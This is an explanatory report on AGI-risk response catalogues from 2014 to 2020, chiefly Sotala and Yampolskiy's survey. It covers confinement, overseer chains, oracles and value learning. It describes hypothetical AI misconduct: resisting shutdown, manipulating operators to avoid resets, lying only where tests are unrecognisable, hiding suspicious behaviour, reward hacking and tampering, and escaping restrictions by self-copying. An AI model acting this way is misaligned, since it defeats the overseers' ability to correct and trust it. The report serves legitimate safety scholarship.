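# Catalogues of proposed responses to catastrophic AGI risk, 2014 to 2020

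## What the catalogues are and how their influence can be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including tasks new to it. People have worried that they might lose control of such a system for about as long as computers have existed. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines too fast for anyone to interrupt. Proposals for responding to the danger were scattered across journals, conference papers, blogs and personal websites. Between 2014 and 2020 a few researchers collected and categorized them. This report calls the resulting papers catalogues, and four of them matter most.

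The earliest catalogue, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), surveys proposals. *Physica Scripta* published it online in December 2014 and in print the following year, so it is cited with either date. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists the problems researchers had found and then the ideas for solving them. Two more catalogues appeared in mid-2020. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lays out twenty-nine research directions, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares complete plans for training a safe system.

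| Year | Authors | What the catalogue sorts | Main categories or criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Proposals | Action by society; external constraints (limits placed on an AGI from outside); internal constraints (features of its own design or motivation) |
| 2018 | Everitt and colleagues | Problems, then design ideas | Giving a system the right goals; keeping it to them; its willingness to accept correction; security; safe learning; intelligibility; consequences for society |
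| 2020 | Critch and Krueger | Research directions | One or many humans, with one or many AI systems; within each pairing, how people comprehend, instruct and control the systems |
| 2020 | Hubinger | Complete proposals | Whether the training objective is a good one; whether the trained system really pursues it; whether developers could afford the training; whether the result would be useful enough |

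The third column matters for judging influence because people can carry out a proposal or drop it, whereas a problem or a research direction can only attract work. The catalogues also differ in scope. Hubinger considers only ways of building advanced AI by machine learning and leaves out, for example, a worldwide agreement not to build it, so his omission of regulation doesn't show what he thinks of it.

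### The danger the authors had in mind

Sotala and Yampolskiy call a risk catastrophic if it might seriously harm people's well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people, and existential if it threatens human extinction. An accident that killed fifty million people would therefore be catastrophic but not existential. They focus on harm that an AGI's owners did not intend. They mention that a group could also use AGI to seize power, but they don't pursue that case.

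Critch and Krueger consider only extinction, because it is a fairly concrete outcome that nearly everyone agrees should be avoided. They also don't rely on the concept of AGI, because a system might endanger humanity without being general. They compare such a system to a virus, which can destroy a far more complex organism just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

A machine could be dangerous even if nobody designed it to be hostile. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily abandon a pointless goal for a better one. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system built to compute the decimals of π, which would use its intelligence for that task and never conclude that art or human happiness was more worthwhile. If the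 thesis holds, good goals have to come from the designers because intelligence does not protect against bad ones, though this does not mean that bad goals are likely.

Unrelated goals can require the same means. The π machine finds more decimals if it has more computers, and finds none if someone switches it off. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro concluded that acquiring resources, preserving oneself, improving oneself and keeping one's present goals are useful for almost any purpose. A powerful system might therefore take what people need, or resist being shut down, out of indifference. Everitt and colleagues note exceptions. For example, an agent might benefit from changing its own goals so that it always honours contracts, since others would then deal with it more readily. A more basic objection is that the argument assumes a system that plans towards goals. Eric Drexler,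 an engineer who writes on advanced technology, suggested that a collection of specialised AI tools could reach superhuman ability without containing any such planner. Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen reply that owners would have strong reasons to turn tools into agents, because agents can take over more of the work. This dispute is relevant to several of the catalogued proposals, which involve building something that does not act on its own.

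The remaining step is that human values are hard to write down. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that a machine programmed to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to supply. Getting most values right might not be enough. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AGI that respects everything people care about except novelty, and that fills the solar system with minds repeating one excellent experience for ever. This is the weakest of the arguments, since values have differed widely between cultures and generations, and a small core of them might suffice. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept this but note that it is unclear what the core would include. Their definition of "safe" requires only that an AGI respect the basic values nearly all humans share, such as not destroying humanity and not reprogramming people's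 brains by force.

The catalogues add a requirement that many proposals fail to meet. Even if one careful team builds a safe AGI, something must ensure that nearly all other AGIs are also safe, or stop the unsafe ones from doing much harm.

### Soft and hard takeoff

How fast AGIs gain power determines which responses have time to work. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with them and correcting them. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy took these terms from Bugaj and Goertzel, who had defined a hard takeoff as taking months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extended the period because even a few years might be too short for society to react. Bugaj and Goertzel also described a capped scenario, in which all AGIs are kept at roughly human level.

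A hard takeoff could happen in several ways. If cheap computers are already plentiful when someone writes the software for an AGI, it could be copied millions of times almost at once. Machines might design faster machines, with each generation arriving sooner than the last. A system might also design a more intelligent successor, which then designs a still more intelligent one.

A soft takeoff can also become a hard one. Suppose that AI systems take over half of the work of AI development and do their half instantly. Development then goes twice as fast, which looks manageable. If the human share later falls from one half to one hundredth, development becomes about fifty times faster again. (Sotala and Yampolskiy put this jump at ninety-nine times, which fits the gain over having no automation at all.) Most of the acceleration comes at the end, after years that gave little cause for alarm.

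Many proposals work only under a soft takeoff, because they rely on people teaching or adjusting a system step by step. Goertzel and Pitt, for instance, wanted AGIs and humans to work out together which values humans would like to see realised. The scheme fails if an AGI takes control before this process is finished. But a slow transition is also risky, because it leaves room for many competing AGIs, and those least constrained by human values might win.

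The likelihood of a hard takeoff was an open question when the catalogues appeared. Everitt and colleagues report Walsh's objections to the idea, including that a dog that thinks faster still loses at chess and that self-improvement may bring diminishing returns. Bostrom's opposing argument relies on speed alone, since a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do more than a thousand years of thinking in a day. Everitt and colleagues found Walsh's objections far from conclusive and saw little consensus on what would follow AGI.

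### Reward functions and reinforcement learning

Everitt and colleagues considered reinforcement learning the most promising framework for building AGI, and much of the catalogued material concerns its faults. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in situation s. Over many trials, the agent learns to act in the way that gives the highest expected value of R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …, regardless of any effects the reward function leaves out.

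A household robot might earn one point for each dirty plate it loads into the dishwasher. Its owner wants a tidy kitchen, but the reward function covers only plates. After dinner, the robot can earn six points by clearing the table, or thirty if it also smears clean plates with butter and loads those. Training will push it towards dirtying the clean plates. Everitt and colleagues cite a real case from Clark and Amodei, in which a subtle mistake in the reward function led a boat-racing agent to go round in circles and crash into obstacles instead of winning the race.

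Even with a better rule for plates, a more capable robot might find the counter that stores its points and change the number directly. The reward function would then be correct, but the agent would have corrupted the signal. Everitt and colleagues treat the specification of a reward separately from its corruption because the two faults need different remedies. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that reward keeps an AGI safe only for as long as humans can prevent it from collecting reward in ways they do not want.

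### Four grades of influence

An idea from a catalogue may appear in later research that the catalogue did not influence. A citation is only weak evidence of influence. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 researchers from many fields how much particular references had influenced the choices they made in their own papers. Of the 17,154 references in the sample, 54 per cent had had minor or very minor influence, where "minor" meant something like an extra sentence in the discussion. The estimated chance that a reference had shaped at least a core part of the citing paper rose from 6.2 per cent for a work with one citation to 15.6 per cent for a work with a thousand. The researchers had found only about 58 per cent of their references before or early in the project, and a paper found during the write-up can hardly have guided the design.

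These are people's own reports of what influenced them, and they may forget some influences or remember others in a flattering way. However, the reports are consistent with a smaller survey. *All Fingers are not Equal* (2016), a study of how to identify important references automatically, asked researchers about a few selected papers they had written and found that around 16 per cent of the references were highly influential.

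A later line of work counts as guided by a catalogue if it cites the catalogue for the idea in question, or if its authors say they took the idea from it. A bibliography entry alone or a general pointer to "earlier surveys" does not qualify. The other categories are shared ancestry, where the later work and the catalogue both drew on the same earlier source; resemblance, where the ideas match but there is only the similarity and no recorded link; and no successor, where nobody took up the idea.

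If later work credits a catalogue for an idea, the catalogue entry guided that work. If the work instead credits an earlier source that the catalogue also cites, and nothing connects the work with the catalogue, the two have shared ancestry. If the work names no source, it merely resembles the entry, because the idea may have come from the catalogue or from elsewhere. An entry that no one later takes up has no successor, however well the idea might have worked.

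This test cannot prove influence. Hyrkkänen argues in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of how historians trace influences, that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. One would have to show that the later author knew the earlier work, could not have met the idea elsewhere and would not have thought of it alone. The four grades are based only on what the record shows, so they will miss a researcher who read a catalogue and never credited it, and they will sometimes count a citation made only out of courtesy as evidence of influence.

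One catalogue may have influenced another without any record of it, because few people worked in the field. Sotala and Hubinger both wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and Everitt and colleagues thank Sotala for his comments. Similar ideas are also likely to have come from shared sources. Sotala and Yampolskiy were collecting other people's ideas and credit the originators, whose work later researchers could read directly. They also acknowledge that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014 after they had written their survey, discusses many of the same proposals, so later researchers could have found them there instead.

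Resemblance to later proposals is especially weak evidence of influence when a catalogue is long. The table at the end of the 2014 survey has thirty-four entries at its lowest level. If each had a one-in-ten chance of occurring to someone later, independently of the other entries and of the survey, the expected number of matches would be between three and four, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9³⁴, or about 97 per cent. The table also includes opposing responses, such as doing nothing because AGI is distant and outlawing AGI, so almost any later policy will match some entry. A match is stronger evidence when it includes an odd detail or a coined term that a second author would be unlikely to think of alone.

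## 2014: a survey in three categories

Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted proposals into action by society, external constraints and internal constraints, and they passed judgement on each group.

### From a blog draft to a journal

The survey began as a draft on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worried about AGI. It was open for comments for a week in November, evidently of 2012. In *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser explained that they had never met anyone who knew all the proposals, and that they hadn't known them all themselves. They also admitted to commenting from an "SI-ish point of view". SI was the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, which Luke Muehlhauser then ran. He is not listed as an author on the final version, though Sotala and Yampolskiy thank him for extensive help.

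The three had hoped to place the paper in a sequel to the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Instead, MIRI published it as a technical report in 2013 because, at 60 pages, it was too long for a journal. When Sotala and Yampolskiy released it, Sotala gave its length as 82 pages, with over 250 references, and said he had done the vast majority of the work.

The AGI survey eventually appeared in a journal thanks to a meeting in Stockholm. On 17 March 2014 the mathematician Olle Häggström brought speakers on emerging technologies to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The programme posted by Häggström (2014) lists a talk by Yampolskiy surveying responses to AGI risk, particularly his own. The speakers' papers went to *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal linked to the Academy. Baum (2014) contributed *The great downside dilemma for risky emerging technologies*, on whether society should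 accept technologies that promise large benefits but might cause disaster. The journal received the AGI survey on 15 April and published it, at 33 pages, on 19 December 2014.

In May 2015, *Corrigendum* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) corrected part of the survey's reference list without changing its arguments. *The technological singularity* (Callaghan, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a book Yampolskiy co-edited, reprinted the survey as two chapters, one on risks and one on responses. The chapter on responses has some new entries, including approval-directed agents, which choose the actions they expect an overseer to approve of.

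The journal version closes with a table of every proposal. The entries below are the same, and the last column adds the authors' verdicts.

| Class | Category | Entries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Do nothing | AGI is distant; little risk, no action needed; let them kill us | Rejected |
| | Integrate AGIs into society | Legal and economic controls; foster positive values | Needs safe AGIs first |
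| | Regulate research | Review boards; encourage safety research; differential technological progress; international mass surveillance | Supported, though perhaps infeasible |
| | Enhance human capabilities | Not subdivided | Might buy time |
| | Relinquish the technology | Outlaw AGI; restrict hardware | Not viable |
| External | Confinement | Safe questions; virtual worlds; resetting the AGI; checks and balances | Useful first line of defence |
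| | Enforcement by AGIs | Not subdivided | Depends on internal constraints |
| Internal | Oracle AI | Not subdivided | Stepping stone |
| | Top-down approaches | Three laws; categorical imperative; principle of voluntary joyous growth; utilitarianism; value learning | Only value learning is promising |
| | Bottom-up and hybrid approaches | Evolutionary invariants; evolved morality; reinforcement learning; human-like AGI | Only human-like AGI has some promise |
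| | AGI Nanny | Not subdivided | Some promise, but may not work |
| | Formal verification | Not subdivided | Very hard, worth attempting |
| | Motivational weaknesses | High discount rates; easily satiable goals; calculated indifference; programmed restrictions; legal machine language | Useful, but not enough alone |

### Responses by society

Doing nothing counts as a proposal because serious people have argued for it. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it makes sense only for someone who is confident that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter.

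The computer scientist Gordon Bell and the psychologist Steven Pinker thought AGI was remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures. The survey answers that AI experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and have no evident skill at predicting it. This is equally a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AGI is near.

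They also compare AGI with asteroids. Many models predict one civilisation-threatening impact every 500,000 years or more, although some cannot rule out one every 100,000 years. Even the higher rate implies a chance of just under 0.1 per cent per century, and people generally agree that asteroid impacts are worth studying. The authors thought the chance of AGI within a century was considerably higher than that.

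The two numbers are not quite comparable, because an impact of that size is by definition a disaster, while AGI could arrive without causing one. The chance of AGI has to be multiplied by the chance that it goes catastrophically wrong. If AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the century, a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe given its arrival would match the asteroid risk. The corrected comparison still supports the paper's modest conclusion that the topic is worth studying, but only that. It isn't a basis for deciding how much to spend, and the AGI figures are guesses, while the asteroid figures come from models of impact frequency.

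Other writers expected AGI but saw little danger in it. Blay Whitby, who writes on the ethics of AI, pointed out that the most intelligent people have not generally acquired the most authority. The survey responds that an AGI could be dangerous without being a genius, since it could copy itself, think faster than people and coordinate closely with its copies. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, argued that no stand-alone computer could match the distributed intelligence of a whole society. The survey responds that an AGI could be distributed too, and might come to make up most of the network.

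On whether it was too early to start, the authors agree with Yudkowsky that research might show whole classes of AGI design to be unsafe, and that it would be better to learn this before anyone had invested heavily in them. The last belief also had defenders, including the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who thought that machines more intelligent than people would be worthy replacements for them. Bostrom replied that such successors might not be conscious, or might have no use for friendship, art or anything else people value.

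Proponents of integrating AGIs into society accept the danger and rely on institutions to manage it. The economist Robin Hanson thought people should worry less about what AGIs want and more about whether they obey the law. Young workers could band together and take retirees' savings, but they don't, and law-abiding AGIs might likewise let humanity retire on its wealth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil hoped that a society with good values would produce AGIs with good values.

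The authors doubt that AGIs would keep such a bargain once people had nothing to offer. They cite Britain's horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. All the horses could have kept working at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. AGIs could also technically respect property rights and still ruin people, for example by selling them addictive substances or talking them into bad trades. An AGI with the wrong goals might behave well for as long as people were teaching and testing it.

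An integrated society would therefore need strong enforcement against unsafe AGIs, and because humans alone could not provide it for long, safe AGIs would have to do the enforcing. Integration would also fail in a hard takeoff, whereas a safe design might succeed in a hard or soft one, so the authors would rather put the effort into design. This is a persuasive argument for prioritizing design, but it does not show that legal preparation is useless. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, argued more moderately that adding legal and economic controls makes a strategy sturdier.

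The survey is more favorable to regulation. Yampolskiy and a co-author wanted boards to review AGI research in the way that university boards review medical experiments, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Wilson's plan, possibly the most detailed, was a treaty requiring states to regulate dangerous research, or suspend it temporarily, once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern. John McGinnis, a law professor, wanted governments to leave development alone and fund safety research instead. Bostrom's differential technological progress covers both approaches, since it means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The two are difficult to tell apart. Better computer networks, for example, might give a hostile AGI more machines to seize, or they might be harder to attack.

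Any of these rules would have to hold worldwide, since one uncooperative country could undo them. AGI research needs far less visible infrastructure than nuclear weapons do, and nobody had found a clear line between AGI and narrower AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, suggested machine inspectors that could report treaty violations and nothing else, so that a state could give them access to all its secrets. The economist James Miller was more pessimistic and thought a country might launch a nuclear first strike if it believed a rival was about to build AGI.

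The authors still favoured regulation. Many technologies have come under international control, and an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible scenarios. They didn't say which form of regulation would work best, and they expected none in the near future because mainstream academics did not take the threat seriously.

Human enhancement would let people keep up with AGIs. Its most ambitious form is mind uploading, which transfers the information in a brain to a computer and runs the mind there. The authors prefer uploading to implants because a mind on a computer can use faster hardware, while a partly biological brain would still be limited by its biological part. If a research team were the first to upload itself and ran a hundred times faster than normal, it could do a century's work on AGI safety in a year.

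But uploading might arrive too late, after AGI has been built. Yudkowsky compared it to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, when building a Boeing 747 is easier. The survey offers the opposing analogy that someone who knows no architecture would do better to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Uploads would also face strange selection pressures, since Hanson expected employers to copy the best workers, which would favor minds that accept deletion as long as a copy survives. The uploaded research team would also hold enormous power. The survey concludes that uploading could narrow the gap between people and AGIs for a while, but that AGIs would probably outpace uploads in the end.

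Relinquishment, or giving up the technology, is possibly the oldest response. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler called for war to the death against machines. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, argued when writing about genetic engineering that societies can give up technologies, and cited how China withdrew from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan abandoned firearms in the 1600s. The authors respond that neither change lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries did give up the pesticide DDT, but it had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none.

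Anthony Berglas, a software engineer, wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but later decided this could not work. Gwern Branwen made the narrower point that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which are easy to regulate and hard to build in secret.

The survey rejects bans and hardware limits together. It cites no known case of people permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology, and no theoretical reason to expect one. This argument works better against bans than against hardware limits. The survey's main objection to regulating AGI is that people could develop it unnoticed. Branwen's proposal to limit hardware addresses that objection, but the survey doesn't respond to it. Permanent abandonment is also a demanding standard, since some supporters of a ban wanted it to last only until a solution was found.

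### Limits from outside

Most writers on the subject thought external constraints might contain an AGI of modest intelligence for a while but would be useless against one far more intelligent than the people controlling it. The constraints also make an AGI less useful, which gives its owners a reason to loosen them.

Confinement, or "boxing", means keeping an AGI in a closed environment from which it cannot communicate without permission. The philosopher David Chalmers noted that a perfectly sealed box would prevent people from even observing the AGI, while a box that lets useful information out also gives the AGI a way to influence whoever reads it. The survey lists four variants, each meant to get some use out of a confined system at an acceptable risk.

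Yampolskiy's safe questions are those that people could answer without a superintelligence. A researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask which to test first. In principle she would find the better one anyway, so the AGI only saves her time. This reasoning is sound for two cures but weakens as the list grows. If she had ten thousand candidate compounds and time to test twenty, the AGI's ranking would determine which ones anybody ever tried.

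People could instead run an AGI in a virtual world and watch its behaviour before deciding whether to release it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered nesting several such worlds, so that an AGI that broke out of one would still be inside another, but did not find the idea very promising. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises the further difficulty that current AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them.

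Resetting means wiping the AGI's memory after each job so that it cannot build up long plans. The mathematician I. J. Good warned that a superhuman machine might prevent a reset by manipulating people. Even without manipulation, people who had come to rely on an AGI could be unwilling to reset it.

Checks and balances are ways of catching a deceptive AGI early. Its operators can mix in questions whose answers they already know, leave tempting resources in forbidden places, or give the same problem to several different AGIs and compare the answers. Suppose one question in ten is a test and the AGI cannot tell which. If it lies twenty times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If it can recognise the tests, it can answer them honestly and lie elsewhere, and the chance drops to zero. The tests may be recognisable because they are the questions people can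 answer. Comparing several AGIs can also fail, because systems that share a flaw or cooperate would give matching answers.

The survey cautiously recommends confinement. It supports creating cheap, ready-made software for it, since a team that developed AGI unexpectedly might have taken no other precautions and its system might be weak enough to contain. However, the survey warns that a team using basic confinement might feel it had done enough.

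Enforcement proposals use AGIs to guard other AGIs. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, proposed a chain of overseers. People cannot check a superintelligence directly, but they may be able to check a system slightly more capable than themselves. That system would check one slightly more capable than itself, and so on up to the superintelligence.

Communication in the chain might break down, or a system might misjudge the more intelligent one above it. Armstrong acknowledged such problems. If each of ten links had a 95 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the whole chain would have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of working. The chain also needs a trusted base. If the lowest AGI is untrustworthy, its reports about the next one are worthless, and so is everything built on them. The authors think that making a trustworthy base may be no easier than making a trustworthy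 superintelligence. They may be too pessimistic, because the base is the one system in the chain that people can examine for themselves, though people would still have to know what to look for.

J. Storrs Hall, who writes on machine ethics, and Goertzel and Pitt proposed a flatter arrangement, in which many AGIs of similar ability would watch one another and stop any that misbehaved. This avoids relying on a weaker mind to control a stronger one, and it might catch a takeoff that humans would miss. It offers no protection if most of the AGIs share a flaw or unite against people. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore regard enforcement as a way of implementing internal constraints, not as an independent proposal.

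### Limits built into the design

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways internal constraints can fail. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers believe it does. In a philosophical failure, the code does what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing. Most of the survey's objections to these designs are about philosophical failure.

An oracle AI is an AGI that only answers questions. That restriction is hard to define, and bad answers can also do harm. An oracle whose goal was to answer accurately might slant its advice so that people gave it more computers, and one whose goal was to answer as many questions as possible might steer people towards easy ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought an oracle could be safe if it were just a calculator, with no goals of its own, and left the decisions to people.

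The survey's main objection is that people would not keep an AGI restricted. In high-frequency trading, programs trade within fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for human approval would lose to its competitors. Some missile-defence systems already gave operators only seconds to accept or override a plan. Miller added that a dying person, or a government losing a war, might reasonably release a dangerous AGI for a small chance of rescue.

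An oracle could also gain control without any change to its software. In 1992, Friedman and Kahn worried about APACHE, a program that advised doctors. If doctors came to follow its recommendations automatically and found them difficult to challenge, the program would in effect be making the clinical decisions. Officials also have a motive to defer to a machine, because following its advice protects them from blame. The survey concludes that an oracle is safer than a free-acting AGI as long as it remains an oracle, and that it is at best a stepping stone.

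An AGI that acts on its own needs safe motives. Top-down approaches start from an ethical theory and try to build a system that follows it. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Asimov wrote several of his stories to show how they go wrong. The laws are too vague to program, and precise versions would conflict in many situations. An AGI that followed classical utilitarianism and maximised happiness might rewire everyone's brain to feel constant pleasure. Under Goertzel's principle of voluntary joyous growth, an AGI would maximise happiness, growth and choice. Goertzel started with happiness alone and added the other two when he found it insufficient.

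Value learning avoids having to choose a theory. Daniel Dewey, an AI risk researcher, proposed giving an AGI a probability distribution over utility functions, which score each outcome by how much people want it. The AGI updates the probabilities as it observes people, and chooses the action a with the highest value of Σ P(U) × E[U | a], where P(U) is the current probability that utility function U is correct and E[U | a] is the expected value of a if it is.

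Suppose a household robot finds papers spread across the kitchen table. It gives a probability of 0.7 to its owner wanting a clear table, in which case tidying is worth 10, and 0.3 to her having carefully arranged the papers, in which case tidying is worth −40. The expected value of tidying is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the robot does better to leave the table alone, which is worth 0. If she then says the mess annoys her and the first probability rises to 0.9, the expected value of tidying becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Uncertainty made the robot careful, and evidence about its owner changed its behaviour without any change to its program.

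The scheme assumes that people have utility functions. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that people's desires change and often violate the axioms that a utility function requires. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has preferences that no utility function can represent. People also have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug but wish he didn't, and an AGI that only watched what he did might learn to supply the drug.

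Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt to deal with this. The AGI would aim at what humanity would want under better conditions, or in his words "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and would follow these wishes where they agree. Nick Tarleton, who found the idea promising, listed among its desirable properties that there should be only one superintelligent AGI and that it should take control of the world.

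Value learning faces severe objections. On one reading, the AGI would have to model everyone on Earth and how they would change as they grew wiser and influenced one another, and it would need to behave safely before it had finished the calculation. There may also be several equally valid ways to extrapolate people's wishes, with no objective grounds for choosing between them. The survey still ranks value learning first among the top-down approaches because it is the only one that takes account of how complicated human values are. That is a good reason to work on value learning, but it does not show that the approach can succeed.

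Bottom-up approaches let an AGI's morality develop instead of specifying it. Hall looked for evolutionary invariants, traits such as honesty and long planning horizons that would survive competition between AGIs and also make them treat people well. The survey objects that competition rewards appearing cooperative while cheating whenever one can get away with it. It adds that cooperation is most beneficial between equals, and cites psychological studies in which people who felt powerful ignored social norms more often and had less compassion for those who suffered. Evolved morality, in which designers would breed AGIs for good behaviour as well as intelligence, has the further problem that good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

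They apply this objection to reinforcement learning too and judge the approach unworkable. Reward would also stop keeping an AGI safe once the AGI could take control of the reward from people. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that AGIs learn to recognise human happiness and treat it as their reward. He later retracted the idea because such an AGI could increase its reward by altering people to be happy against their will. This is a strong argument against relying on reward to control an AGI that can overpower its trainers. It has less force against weaker systems, and developers later trained large language models by reinforcement learning anyway.

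Human-like designs were the only bottom-up approach described favorably in the survey. If an AGI learned and reasoned much as people do, it might pick up values that are too complicated to write down. One candidate was LIDA, a cognitive architecture in which many small programs compete for the system's attention. Some of these programs could detect morally relevant features of a situation and form coalitions to bring them to the system's attention.

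The resemblance would have to be close, however, and nobody knew how close. Humans are also a doubtful model, because they often abuse power and a small brain injury can change a person's behaviour drastically. An AGI that copied the brain closely might also be hard to upgrade, and so would lose ground to less human ones. The authors expected such a design to be less safe than successful value learning but perhaps easier to build.

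Goertzel's AGI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would run a worldwide system of surveillance and robots. It would prevent anyone from building a more advanced AGI and help end disease and poverty. After a fixed period it would hand over control to a better AGI, which people would have designed in the meantime. The plan is attractive because it deals with every other AGI project at once. But the Nanny would need precisely specified goals to do this without harming anyone, and it isn't clear that these goals would be easier to write than those of a free-acting AGI.

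Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Before changing its own code, an AGI might have to prove that the change would preserve its goals and that the changed version would keep to the same rule. Stating what to prove is difficult. Attackers have broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs rested on assumptions that did not match how the protocols worked in practice. "Respects human values" is much harder to formalise than "keeps this message secret", and the authors concede that such proofs may be impossible. They still want people to try because they see no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

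Motivational weaknesses make an AGI easier to control without improving its values. One is a high discount rate, which makes distant rewards count for little. If an AGI halves the value of a reward for each day of delay, a takeover that would yield a million points after thirty days is worth 1,000,000 / 2³⁰ today, or about a thousandth of a point, so the AGI would prefer almost any immediate reward. However, an AGI can reach a distant goal through a series of steps that each bring a quick reward. A high discount rate might also lead it to harm people in the long run, much as humanity harms itself by using up finite resources.

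Shulman proposed giving an AGI goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose it can never receive more than 1 unit of reward and gets 0.99 for cooperating. If a failed rebellion earns no reward, rebelling has a higher expected reward than cooperating only when its chance of success is above 99 per cent. Humans would keep the power to cut off the reward if they suspected misbehaviour. As the authors note, this could also teach the AGI to hide anything that might look suspicious.

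Armstrong's calculated indifference would make an AGI not care about a particular event, such as the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware, so that it had no reason to prevent it. Programmed restrictions are rules such as a limit on how fast the AGI may improve itself. The AGI might work around such a rule, for instance by building a copy of itself without it. Legal machine language would let governments write laws that engineers could program directly into robots. The survey considers all these devices worth studying but advises against relying on them to control a superintelligence, and it expects an arms race to tempt people to remove them.

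### What the authors favoured

Sotala and Yampolskiy consider regulation, human enhancement, confinement, oracle AI and motivational weaknesses the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they favour value learning and consider human-like architectures the less reliable alternative. Formal verification would support both, because an AGI of either kind that rewrote itself would need to be sure that it would keep its motives.

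The split follows from how capable the authors expected AGIs to become. They thought confinement, oracles and motivational weaknesses could help a cautious team with a system of limited intelligence, but would not stop a careless team elsewhere. They also expected that someone would eventually build an AGI that acted freely. They introduce two societal proposals, regulation and enhancement, as among the most promising, but conclude only that these "could also help to somewhat reduce" the risk. They agree with those who see research into safe AGI as the primary solution.

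The authors had a stake in some of these choices. Yampolskiy had worked on confinement, safe questions and review boards, and Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, was MIRI's best-known researcher. The authors criticise all these ideas at length and say openly that they have no final answers. But the ranking is the judgement of two people close to one school of thought, and they had no experiments on AGI to check it against.

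### Proposals that fit more than one category

The three categories overlap more than the table suggests. Oracle AI is listed under internal constraints, but engineers could build an oracle in two ways. They could design a system with no aim beyond answering questions, which would be an internal constraint. Or they could take an ordinary goal-directed AGI and block every output except text, which would be confinement. The difference matters if the block fails, because the confined agent would still have plans to carry out. The survey comes close to making this point when it compares the temptation to release an oracle with the temptation to release a boxed AGI.

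Enforcement by AGIs constrains other systems externally, but it works only if the enforcing AGIs have safe motives, which must come from their internal design. Motivational weaknesses are internal features meant to make external control work. The AGI Nanny needs safe internal goals and acts as an external constraint on all other AGIs. Because it also acts as a global regulator, it appears under international surveillance as well. Omohundro's plan to use tightly restricted AI systems to help design more capable ones is discussed under oracle AI, formal verification and programmed restrictions.

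According to the survey, its proposals are not mutually exclusive and several may have to work together, so the overlap between categories doesn't refute the scheme. But it does make it hard to trace influence by whole category. For example, a laboratory that uses one AI system to monitor another could count as a success for external constraints if one looks at the monitored system, or for internal constraints if one looks at the monitor.

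## 2014 to 2017: research agendas list problems to solve

The 2014 survey collected proposed responses to AGI risk, such as outlawing the technology, confining an AGI or teaching it human values. Over the next three years, researchers wrote several research agendas, which list problems people could start working on. For example, a doctoral student can try to make an image classifier notice when its training examples are ambiguous, even though only a future laboratory could build an AGI that learns what humanity wants.

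MIRI announced the earliest of five such agendas in *Our new technical research agenda overview* on 23 December 2014, four days after *Physica Scripta* published the survey. The agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), covers six mostly mathematical topics. In 2015 about 8,600 people signed an open letter on AI that came with a list of research priorities from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published these priorities as a paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

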